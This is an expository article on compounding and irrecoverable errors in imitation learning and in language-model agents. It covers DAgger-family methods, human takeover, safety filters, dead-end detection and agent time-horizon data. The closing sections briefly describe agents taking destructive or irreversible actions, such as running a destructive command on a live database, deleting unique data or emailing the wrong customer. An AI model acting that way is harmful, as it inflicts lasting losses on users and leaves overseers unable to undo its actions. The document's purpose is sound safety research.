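Noise injection leaves the expert in control, but the expert must also correct for the noise. In the system with a motor limit, noise of up to 0.2 per step moves the boundary from 4 to 3.2, just as gusts of that size did. An expert that works at 3.5 without difficulty could therefore lose control of the system during a demonstration with injected noise.

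Reweighting in a simulator, adding noise to finished recordings and retrieving old demonstrations avoid these falls during training, but they move the risk to deployment, where the learner may meet the real edge for the first time. HG-DAgger and RaC let the learner make its own errors but rely on someone to take over before it is too late. In the engine-lever simulation, most of the collisions happened within the first second, which left hardly any time to take over.

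## Remedies for irrecoverable mistakes

A remedy for an irrecoverable mistake has to act before the mistake happens or make it recoverable. To reduce the chance of the mistake, a developer can weight fatal errors more heavily in training, bring in a person before one occurs, or block the fatal action. The developer can also change the environment so that the system can recover from the mistake.

### Training on what an error costs

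DAgger gives a wobble on a straight road and a swerve at an unguarded bend the same weight, which is why it can come to prefer a policy that falls. AggreVaTe, by Ross and Bagnell, records the cost of what happens next instead. Each run produces one training example:

1. The learner drives from the start to a randomly chosen step.
2. At that step, the car takes an exploratory action, which may be a random one.
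3. The expert takes over and drives to the end of the run.
4. A computer records the state, the step, the action and the total cost from that step on.

The algorithm adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy to pick actions with a low recorded cost. In the first round, the expert also controls the opening part. The definition of $u$ uses the same handover as step 3, so the recorded costs measure how much loss each error adds.

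Suppose a limited model must err either in 5% of states, always on straight stretches where an error loses one step, or in 1% of states, always at unguarded bends where an error loses 500. DAgger selects the model that errs at the bends because its error rate is lower. AggreVaTe selects the model that errs on the straights because its average loss is 0.05 steps per decision, compared with 5 for the other.

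After enough rounds, the guarantee is

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\,\epsilon_{\text{class}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the smallest average extra cost-to-go per decision that any available policy achieves on the states from training. There is no separate $u$, because $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ already counts each error at its cost. If the best available policy in CLIFF has a 0.001 chance of erring at each of 100 steps, $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is about 0.05 and the bound is about 5, close to the true loss of 4.9. The learner still needs a tiny error rate at the brink. AggreVaTe only affects which errors a limited learner makes.

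The method needs a lot of data. If one step in a 1,000-step run is at an unguarded bend, and one of ten steering angles there is fatal, trying a random angle at a random step in each run would test the fatal combination about once in 10,000 runs, and the car would fall each time it did. Ross and Bagnell call random exploration simple and effective but inefficient, and suggest algorithms that choose more carefully which actions to try. They also allow the expert to supply the cost directly, so a driver could report that a swerve would be fatal without anyone trying it.

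AggreVaTe also assumes that someone as good as the expert will do the rest of the driving, which makes the narrow road between cliffs look safer than it is for the learner. An older algorithm, SEARN, has the learner's current policy finish the run instead, so its estimates would include the learner's own falls. Ross and Bagnell consider such runs impractical for imitation learning.

### AggreVaTeD

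Retraining on all past data takes longer every round. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, adapted the method to neural networks by adjusting the weights $\theta$ a little after each batch of runs and then discarding the batch. The adjustment follows the gradient

$$\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big[Q^*_t(s_t,a_t)-V^*_t(s_t)\big]$$

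where $V^*_t$ is the expert's own expected cost from that state on. The bracket is the loss the action adds, and training makes an action less likely in proportion to it. Other things being equal, a fall that loses 900 steps changes the weights 180 times as much as a wobble that loses five.

In simulation, the learner beat its expert by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8% on the swinging arm Acrobot and by 13.7% on a two-legged walker. On a one-legged hopper, it reached 97% of the expert's score. It can beat an imperfect expert because it looks for actions that lead to high reward instead of copying the expert. The scores are total rewards for the best policy found in each experiment, so they don't show whether the method prevented fatal errors in particular.

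When working out the structure of handwritten algebra, AggreVaTeD scored 0.924 using a policy with memory, while DAgger scored 0.832 using a policy without it. With a simple network without memory, AggreVaTeD scored 0.851 or 0.800, depending on the type of gradient step, so most of its gain over DAgger may come from the memory.

The clearest case for learning from costs is theoretical. Sun and colleagues consider a tree in which each decision leads left or right and only the final branches have costs. No action leads back up, so a wrong turn at the top is irrecoverable. With 1,024 final branches, a learner given the exact cost-to-go of both turns at each fork can rule out half of the remaining branches each time and find the best one after ten comparisons. Without those values, it has to try final branches to learn their costs. If the values are noisy, ruling out half of the tree after one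 comparison could permanently discard the best branch, so the learner has to shift gradually toward the turns with lower estimated costs.

### Handing over before the brink

A human expert who can take control may prevent an irrecoverable mistake that training did not. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed *HG-DAgger* to give the expert this control, partly because labelling without full control of the vehicle can reduce both safety and label quality. The method also learns a threshold for the model's uncertainty, which they use to predict where the trained policy will perform well. HG-DAgger did better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning in simulated and real driving.

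The handover has to come early enough for the person to react. In the system $x_{t+1}=1.25x_t+a_t$, with pushes of at most 1, recovery becomes impossible at $x=4$. The table gives the error below which an alarm has to sound if the learner keeps control for a few more steps:

| Steps until the person has control | Learner does nothing | Learner pushes fully the wrong way |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
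| 2 | 2.56 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.64 | Too late from any state |

If a supervisor's intervention is delayed by four steps, a learner that pushes outwards can go from zero to beyond recovery before the supervisor can stop it. Supervision protects much better against slow drift than against a sudden wrong action.

Constantly watching a robot is also tiring, so some methods let the robot ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses novelty and risk to decide when to hand control to a human, while limiting the demand on human attention. Novelty alone would be a poor warning of irrecoverable mistakes. It would miss the brink in CLIFF, which is the most familiar state in the data because the expert demonstrates it at every step. It could also trigger needless requests for help, such as when a car is in an unfamiliar but safe empty field.

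Takeovers can also make the training data less useful. Wang and Kantor point out that a long stretch of expert control can move the robot far from the states its own policy would reach, so the corrections cover fewer of the situations the policy leads to. They describe recent equipment that lets a person feel the forces on the robot and nudge it without interrupting the policy. This keeps the data closer to the policy's own states, but the person has to make an effort to keep the robot near them.

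### Guarantees for a learner that asks for help

A learner with no supervisor, no prior knowledge and no second chance can't be safe in general. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward, the learner can find out which is which only by trying one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore give the learner a mentor who can show what they would do in the current situation. The learner's payoff in each round is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is its probability of surviving the whole run.

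The aim is for the learner to survive almost as often as the mentor would, while asking the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in every problem. In their example, they divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into equal sections and draw each round's input at random. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the learner predict which is safe in another.

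Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. With the constants from the proof, a wrong action carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly survive.

Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Knowledge also has to carry over between similar situations, a condition that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two states

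$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The mentor's action in state $s'$ is nearly as safe in a nearby state $s$ as the action the mentor would choose there. If safety changes sharply between nearby states, $L$ is large and the guarantee is proportionally weaker.

The algorithm runs an ordinary learner and adds a check:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The algorithm finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor answered with that same action.
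3. If that situation is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the algorithm asks the mentor and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise it carries out the proposal. It also asks at random now and then, to keep the learner improving.

Ordinary online learning keeps the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds to $L\varepsilon$, so the total added risk approaches zero as the run gets longer.

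*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to tasks with no resets, in which the learner also has to earn rewards and its actions determine which states it reaches later. A learner can earn less reward than its mentor by acting worse in the states it reaches, or by reaching worse states. To limit the second loss, the proof uses the fact that the algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the assumptions. This limits how far the learner's frequency of reaching any given set of states can fall below the mentor's, and therefore how much reward it can lose by reaching worse states.

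Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow at most as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This is less than proportional to $T$, but only just. Without constant factors, the bound on questions gives:

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps with a question | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
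| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Their learner starts without any recordings, and they expect that providing some would considerably reduce the number of questions it asks. The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. The theory assumes that the mentor answers before the learner acts, so it doesn't cover the delays in the table above. Even if all these conditions were met, the learner would be only about as safe as its mentor.

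Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so a learner could eventually ask about each one. The 2025 result is valuable mainly because it shows that, in principle, a learner can stay safe while becoming more independent, even if no situation ever recurs exactly.

### Recognising a dead end

The learner could also try to predict which actions lead to states with no way out. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, studied this in intensive care. They define a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever treatments follow. To find such states, they set the reward to −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, with no discount for deaths further in the future. If $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected total reward after treatment $a$, then $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest probability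 of death that any later treatment could achieve. Their rule limits how often a policy may choose the treatment:

$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability 0.8, the rule allows a policy to choose it at most 20% of the time. A treatment that certainly leads to a dead end is forbidden. The limit is lenient when the outcome is uncertain, though. A policy that chose the first treatment 20% of the time at each of ten decisions would have about an 83% chance of reaching a dead end or death, so a careful policy would stay far below the limit.

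Fatemi and colleagues applied the idea to records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They summarised each patient's condition every four hours and grouped treatments into 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. One network estimated the unavoidable risk of death and another the chance of reaching recovery. At the stricter of two warning levels, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

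It also identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If these rates apply to the whole group, about eight warnings were correct and five were false. The share of false warnings would be high despite the low false positive rate because most patients survived.

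It is harder to establish whether these patients were beyond help. The definition requires that even the best treatment would fail, but the researchers flagged patients using the *median* estimate across the 25 treatments, because estimates for rarely used treatments were unreliable. Their strict threshold for the risk network was also only −0.25, on a scale where −1 means certain death. A patient could therefore be flagged when most treatments looked bad but one might have worked. The end point was the last useful record before death, which sometimes came when doctors withdrew support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors stop treating patients they consider hopeless, those patients' conditions will look hopeless in the records even if treatment could have helped.

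In a smaller analysis of patients whose records covered the hours around their first flag, 77 survived and 74 died. The flag in this analysis included a more sensitive warning level, and it marked danger rather than a point of no return. The estimates for the two groups were similar before the flag and diverged afterwards, and doctors had treatments available with better estimated prospects than the ones they chose. This suggests that some deaths were preventable, but the evidence for the better treatments comes from the same networks. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital, and they warn against treating even the strict flags as proven dead ends or using them to withhold care.

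Scarce data can also make safe states look fatal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) describes this problem in an earlier method, Recovery RL, which rates a state's danger by what would happen if the current task policy continued. In a rarely explored state, that policy may still be poor, so the method treats the state as a dead end and keeps the learner away. The learner then collects no data that could correct the rating. In the 2023 method, the rating is based on whether the safest policy could avoid failure. With exact values, this lets the learner explore more without loss of safety, but in practice the method has to estimate what the safest policy could do.

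### Why replanning works until a dead end appears

Planning programs face the same difficulty when actions can fail. A simple approach is to plan as if every action had a predictable result and make a new plan whenever something else happens. FF-Replan, which works this way, did better on competition problems than planners designed to handle probabilities. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, examined when such success should be expected.

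One of their examples is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. People nearby would certainly put the ladder back if asked. The climber could also climb down alone, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome treats the climb as certain to succeed, and chooses it because it takes fewer steps than calling for help. In 40% of cases the climber dies, and replanning cannot help.

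Replanning would work well if a fall only put the climber back on the roof unhurt. The climber would need 1.67 attempts on average, and ignoring the probabilities would waste a little time. The planner's choice also matters only if the dead end is avoidable. If no people were nearby, climbing would be the only way down, and a planner that considered the probabilities would take the same risk.

Some tasks offer no completely safe route. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) note in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that this is common when actions can fail or resources are limited. The planner can then look for the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal. This criterion ignores time, so if the climber had a rope that worked 80% of the time, the planner would choose it over the 60% climb even if the rope took an hour longer. It would make the same choice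 if the rope were only slightly safer than the climb.

### A safety filter

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would take the system out of the recoverable set. The learner underneath can be any policy, including one that nobody understands. A common way to write the check is a control barrier condition. It uses a function $h$ that is positive inside a chosen safe set and zero on its boundary, and requires

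$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\gamma\le1$$

The margin may shrink by at most a share $\gamma$ per step, so it never becomes negative.

In the system $x_{t+1}=1.25x_t+a_t$, the recoverable set ends at 4, so a developer might keep the error within 3.6 by choosing $h(x)=3.6-|x|$. The condition becomes

$$|1.25x+a|\le3.6\gamma+(1-\gamma)|x|$$

For positive $x$, this means that $a$ can be at most $3.6\gamma-(0.25+\gamma)x$. (There is a matching limit on pushes that would overshoot on the other side.) The filter leaves a permitted action alone and otherwise picks the closest permitted one:

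| Current error $x$ | Largest action allowed, $\gamma=1$ | Largest action allowed, $\gamma=0.2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 (motor limit) | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 (motor limit) | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 (motor limit) | −0.18 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.63 |
| 3.6 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

At 3.6, the filter requires a push of 0.9, which the motor can supply. If the developer had set the limit at 5, the filter would require a push of 1.25 at that limit, which is more than the motor can supply, so no permitted action would exist. A filter therefore has to keep the system inside the recoverable set, or a smaller set in which a safe action always remains, and not just out of states that have already failed.

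A cautious filter can slow the task even when it works. Suppose the system must move from 0 to beyond 3. This takes three steps with $\gamma=1$ and nine with $\gamma=0.2$, because the filter slows the approach to the boundary. A small $\gamma$ gives a person more time to notice trouble, but it also interferes with many harmless actions.

The filter also needs an accurate model. If the error really grows by 30% per step instead of 25%, the point of no return is at 3.33, not 4. The filter would then allow errors as large as 3.6, which the motor can't correct. A 4% mistake in the growth factor moves the boundary by 17%. With a limit of 3 and $\gamma=1$, the same faulty model would let the error rise to about 3.16, which is still recoverable. The extra margin makes the filter safer by ruling out states that an accurate model would have allowed.

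Even a perfect filter doesn't teach the learner to return to zero. Take the learner that pushes too weakly, with $a=-0.2x$, so that its error grows by 5% per step. With $\gamma=0.2$, the filter first intervenes when $x$ passes 2.88, after which the error approaches 3.6 and stays near it. If every step away from zero adds 1 to the loss, the filtered run loses as much as the unfiltered one. But an expert who takes over near the limit can bring the system back to zero in 11 steps. The filter has turned an irrecoverable mistake into a compounding error, which the learner still has to learn to correct.

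A filter is useful alongside DAgger. On the mountain road where training with basic DAgger caused about 12 falls, the learner could drive with a filter and receive labels near the edge without going over it. The developer should keep using the filter after training, because the learner has practised only in states that the filter let it reach. The labels must also record the expert's action, not the filter's, because the filter may only hold the car at the edge of the safe region when the expert would steer back to the lane centre.

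### Resets, undo and spare capacity

Changing the environment can make the same action less harmful. In CLIFF, a learner with a 0.001 chance of falling at each step loses 9,001 of 10,000 steps on average. If someone puts it back on the path 50 steps after each fall, it loses fewer than 500, although it falls more often in total because it can fall again after each return. Its chance of falling at each step on the path is unchanged, but $u$ drops from 10,000 to 50.

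Much of the theory of learning by trial and error assumes resets of this kind, or that the learner can always return by itself. Plaut and colleagues object that a real car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They also criticise guarantees that compare a learner with a better policy only from the states the learner has already reached. By that measure, a learner trapped in a bad state performs perfectly if every action there is equally bad.

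A simulator can often undo an error by restoring a saved state, but saving takes time, and restoring discards the work done since the save. Suppose saving takes as long as five steps and one step in 1,000 goes wrong. If the system saves every 100 steps, saving adds about 5% to the running time, and repeating lost work adds about another 5%. Saving every 50 steps or every 200 raises the total to about 12.5%. These figures hold only if someone notices the error at once. If someone notices it after 300 steps and the system keeps only its last two saves, both may contain the error.

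Undo also restores only what the system saved. A simulator can restore both a broken glass and the position of the robot's hand, but in a real kitchen, moving the hand back does not repair the glass. A developer may be able to recover from the error by replacing the glass.

Spare capacity can keep an irrecoverable mistake from ending the task. Suppose a robot has to place 100 parts and has a 1% chance of dropping each one out of reach. With exactly 100 parts, it completes the task 37% of the time. One spare part raises this to 73%, two to 92% and three to 98%. A stronger motor is another kind of spare capacity. Both cost money on every run, even when nothing goes wrong, and spare parts don't help if one fault destroys the whole tray.

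A policy trained with resets may learn to rely on them. For example, a shortcut along an edge might save 10 steps but carry a 10% chance of a fall. If a reset after a fall takes 50 steps, the shortcut is worth taking, because falls add only 5 steps on average. In deployment, if there is no reset and a fall loses the 1,000 steps that remain, the average loss is 100 steps. The developer can keep the resets in training but should penalize each fall by the loss it would cause in deployment.

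## The two failures in language models and AI agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text so far. Its output therefore becomes its input, as with the car that receives its previous action and keeps braking. In March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued at a New York University debate that language models are doomed because of this.

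### LeCun's argument

Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The slide that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes gives the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With $e=0.001$, this probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and about 0.005% for 10,000. In posts that the wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun added that training can make $e$ smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He thought a solution would need models that don't generate text autoregressively.

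The formula also gives the chance of getting through CLIFF without falling. It assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that the model never corrects them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether these assumptions describe the systems people use.

LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). The assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong also matters, because it makes difficulty depend only on the number of tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains five hard decisions, each with a 2% chance of error, and the other tokens are safe. The answer is correct 90% of the time. Adding 1,000 tokens of routine explanation would leave that figure unchanged, but the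 formula, using the original answer's average error rate per token, predicts a drop to 82%.

The assumption that the model never corrects an error turns every error into a cliff. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning, then revise it. To see how much this matters, suppose a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability $e$ at each token, and a wrong one gets corrected with probability $c$. The chance that it is correct after $n$ tokens is

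$$\frac{c}{c+e}+\frac{e}{c+e}(1-e-c)^n$$

With $c=0$ this is LeCun's formula. The table uses $e=0.001$ throughout. In the last column, the model can correct all but one in 100 errors.

| Tokens | No correction | $c=0.01$ | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.1$, one error in 100 is final |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 90% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% | 99% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% | 99% | 90% |
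| 100,000 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 37% |

Even a small chance of correction stops the decline if every error can be corrected. If some errors can't be, the exponential decline returns, but at the rate of those errors, which is 100 times lower in this example.

LeCun's definition of $e$ doesn't specify whether correct answers include those in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. If they do, leaving the set of correct answers is irreversible by definition, but $e$ counts only irrecoverable errors and may be tiny. If they don't, $e$ is the ordinary error rate, but leaving the set may do no lasting harm. The argument is alarming only if irrecoverable errors are as common as ordinary mistakes.

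### How often models recover

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how many simple steps a model can carry out in one reply. The prompt assigned numbers to words, and the model had to add up the numbers for a list of those words. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were equally likely at every step and no errors were corrected, this would require about one error per 10,000 steps. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it answered directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. These totals don't show how much of the gain comes from making fewer errors and how much from correcting them.

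Agents, which are models that act through software tools, provide more direct evidence. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents resolved without help. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed the departure city into the browser's address bar. It recognised the problem a step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent got past the error by carrying on, without ever visibly recognising it.

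The recovery rate was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. All the web runs used GPT-5, so a model that reasons well doesn't necessarily recover well. However, the web records had no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries. Smaller models also make errors in most long runs. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made at least one explicit error in 79% of its runs on one agent benchmark and 96% on another, and that its recovery was limited.

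The agent stays in control in all these records, so an unresolved error may still be recoverable. The city in the wrong box, for example, could have been moved to the right one. The counts refute the assumption that models never correct errors, but they give no estimate of $u$, the recoverability constant. In a later debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun still objected to this way of generating text.

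### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether a model's errors make further errors more likely. Each model received one word per turn and had to add the number assigned to that word to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

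This could happen just because the text was getting longer. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. An earlier error therefore didn't automatically make the next answer wrong, and the correct action was always available.

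Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that models trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were much more accurate on long, error-free histories. The largest were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right, but they still got worse as errors increased.

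This is compounding error in the strict sense, and no mistake in the task is irrecoverable. LeCun's constant $e$ can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic, because the error rate can rise after an error even though the model could still act correctly.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering were no less accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: reinforcement learning may train these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, and the models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. For models that answer directly, removing the history helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

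The task is artificial, though the researchers also report self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) later studied a similar failure, in which small agents repeat a tool call just after it has failed. It cites Yang (2026), who found that retries have a higher error rate if the failed attempt is still in the context, the text the model receives as input. Clearing the context removes this influence, but it also removes the information about what went wrong.

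A longer history can also help. Duan and colleagues found that recovering from an error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. A record of a mistake and its correction may therefore be better than no record, though the finding may also reflect that some tasks make every recovery easier.

Agents also keep more than text, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes small mistakes that persist in saved tables, partly edited code or plans. If an early database query leaves out a filter, every later calculation may be done correctly and still give the wrong result. Reasoning from scratch at each step won't help an agent that never checks the table, but someone who found the missing filter could add it and run the query again.

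### The constant-hazard model

METR, a research organisation, measures agents on software and research tasks of different lengths, where length means the time a skilled person needs. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing during every minute of that human time. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

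$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx0.322$$

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work instead of tokens. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them ends the attempt, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. A constant failure rate is weak evidence that agents recover poorly, because the model in the last column of the table above can correct 99% of its errors and its chance of success still eventually declines exponentially.

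Published pairs of horizons allow a simple check. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR reports the 50% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR for the other values.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon reported | Reported ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
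| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | 52 min | 32 min | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the ratio of 80% horizons to 50% horizons was between 0.17 and 0.25. Ord considered 0.25 close enough to his prediction, given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio is much further from his prediction, but its 50% horizon is very uncertain because the test had too few long tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a 50% horizon range of 75 to 350 minutes.

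A low ratio suggests that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because they get better at correcting themselves. In February 2026, Ord adopted the view that the failure rate declines, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same ratio, as Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, even though its failure rate is constant within each task.

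METR reads both horizons from one fitted curve, so their ratio depends only on the curve's slope. Zhao proves more generally that if this ratio is below one quarter, the same curve could come from failure rates that stay constant, fall or rise within each task. Measuring the curve more accurately wouldn't show which of these is happening.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the probability that two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed equals the probability that one run of a task of length $2t$ succeeds, because squaring the success probability $2^{-t/h}$ gives $2^{-2t/h}$. This holds for any mixture of tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length and the runs are independent. If the failure rate falls during a task, the length at which one run matches the two runs is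 more than $2t$, and if the rate rises, that length is less than $2t$.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling rate. For all five leading models in the older release, comparisons between runs from different batches were evidence against a falling rate. In the newer release, this was also true for three of the five models Zhao could test the same way. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the results were unclear for every leading model in the newer release. The data can't confirm that runs are independent, or that task difficulty is distributed the same way at every length.

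A rising failure rate would be consistent with compounding errors, but also with tasks getting harder for the agent faster than they get longer for people. Neither the ratio nor the repeated runs can show whether someone more skilled could have rescued a failed attempt. Testing that requires letting them take over the attempt, as in the expert takeover test.

### Training on the agent's own states

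Developers often train a small agent on recordings of a stronger one, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This is behaviour cloning with the stronger agent as the expert, so the small agent may not have learned what to do after its own first wrong edit.

On-policy distillation trains on the student's own runs instead. For each token the student has written, training compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to it, and uses

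$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(\text{token})}$$

as a score. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05 scores −2.3, so training makes it less likely. Every token gets a score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may provide only a pass or fail for the whole run. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, though, which closed commercial models don't provide. Weak students also tend to fail early, so the teacher ends up scoring runs that were already going nowhere.

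*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the DAgger loop to avoid both problems. The teacher acts on a random share of the turns, which shrinks as training proceeds, and labels every situation with the action it would take. This requires only the teacher's text. In a variant, the student acts up to a randomly chosen turn and the teacher finishes the run. This variant, which the paper calls AggreVaTe-style, borrows only the handover from AggreVaTe. The student is still trained to copy the teacher's actions, regardless of how much harm each error does.

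A teacher model with 30 billion parameters was used to train students with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software projects. The table shows the share of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, that each student solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
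| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style handover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Copying the teacher accounts for most of the improvement. DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation comes to about 17 or 18 tasks, so repeated training runs would be useful to confirm it. (The reinforcement learning runs used a smaller set of 293 training tasks, which makes that comparison less direct.)

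To examine the cause, Li and colleagues also let the 4B student act alone on 100 tasks and measured how far its token probabilities differed from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With supervised fine-tuning, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. With DAgger, the difference stayed near 0.10. Distribution shift would produce this rise under fine-tuning, because further training on the teacher's recordings can make a student less like the teacher in situations the recordings don't cover.

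DAgger also helped early in training. After about 3,000 samples, it solved 20% of a 100-task subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation, probably because the teacher's turns rescued runs that the student would have failed alone. The teacher can rescue a run only if the project can still be repaired. A destructive command in a test copy of a project ruins one training run, but on a company's live database it could destroy the only copy of the data.

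### When an agent's action can't be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into its context and the state of the outside world. An operator can always restore an earlier context by deleting the text that came after it, but can restore the world only in part. The paper's examples of irreversible actions are settling a payment and deleting unique data without a backup. An agent that emails the wrong customer may notice, write to the right one and complete its task, but the wrong customer still has the first message.

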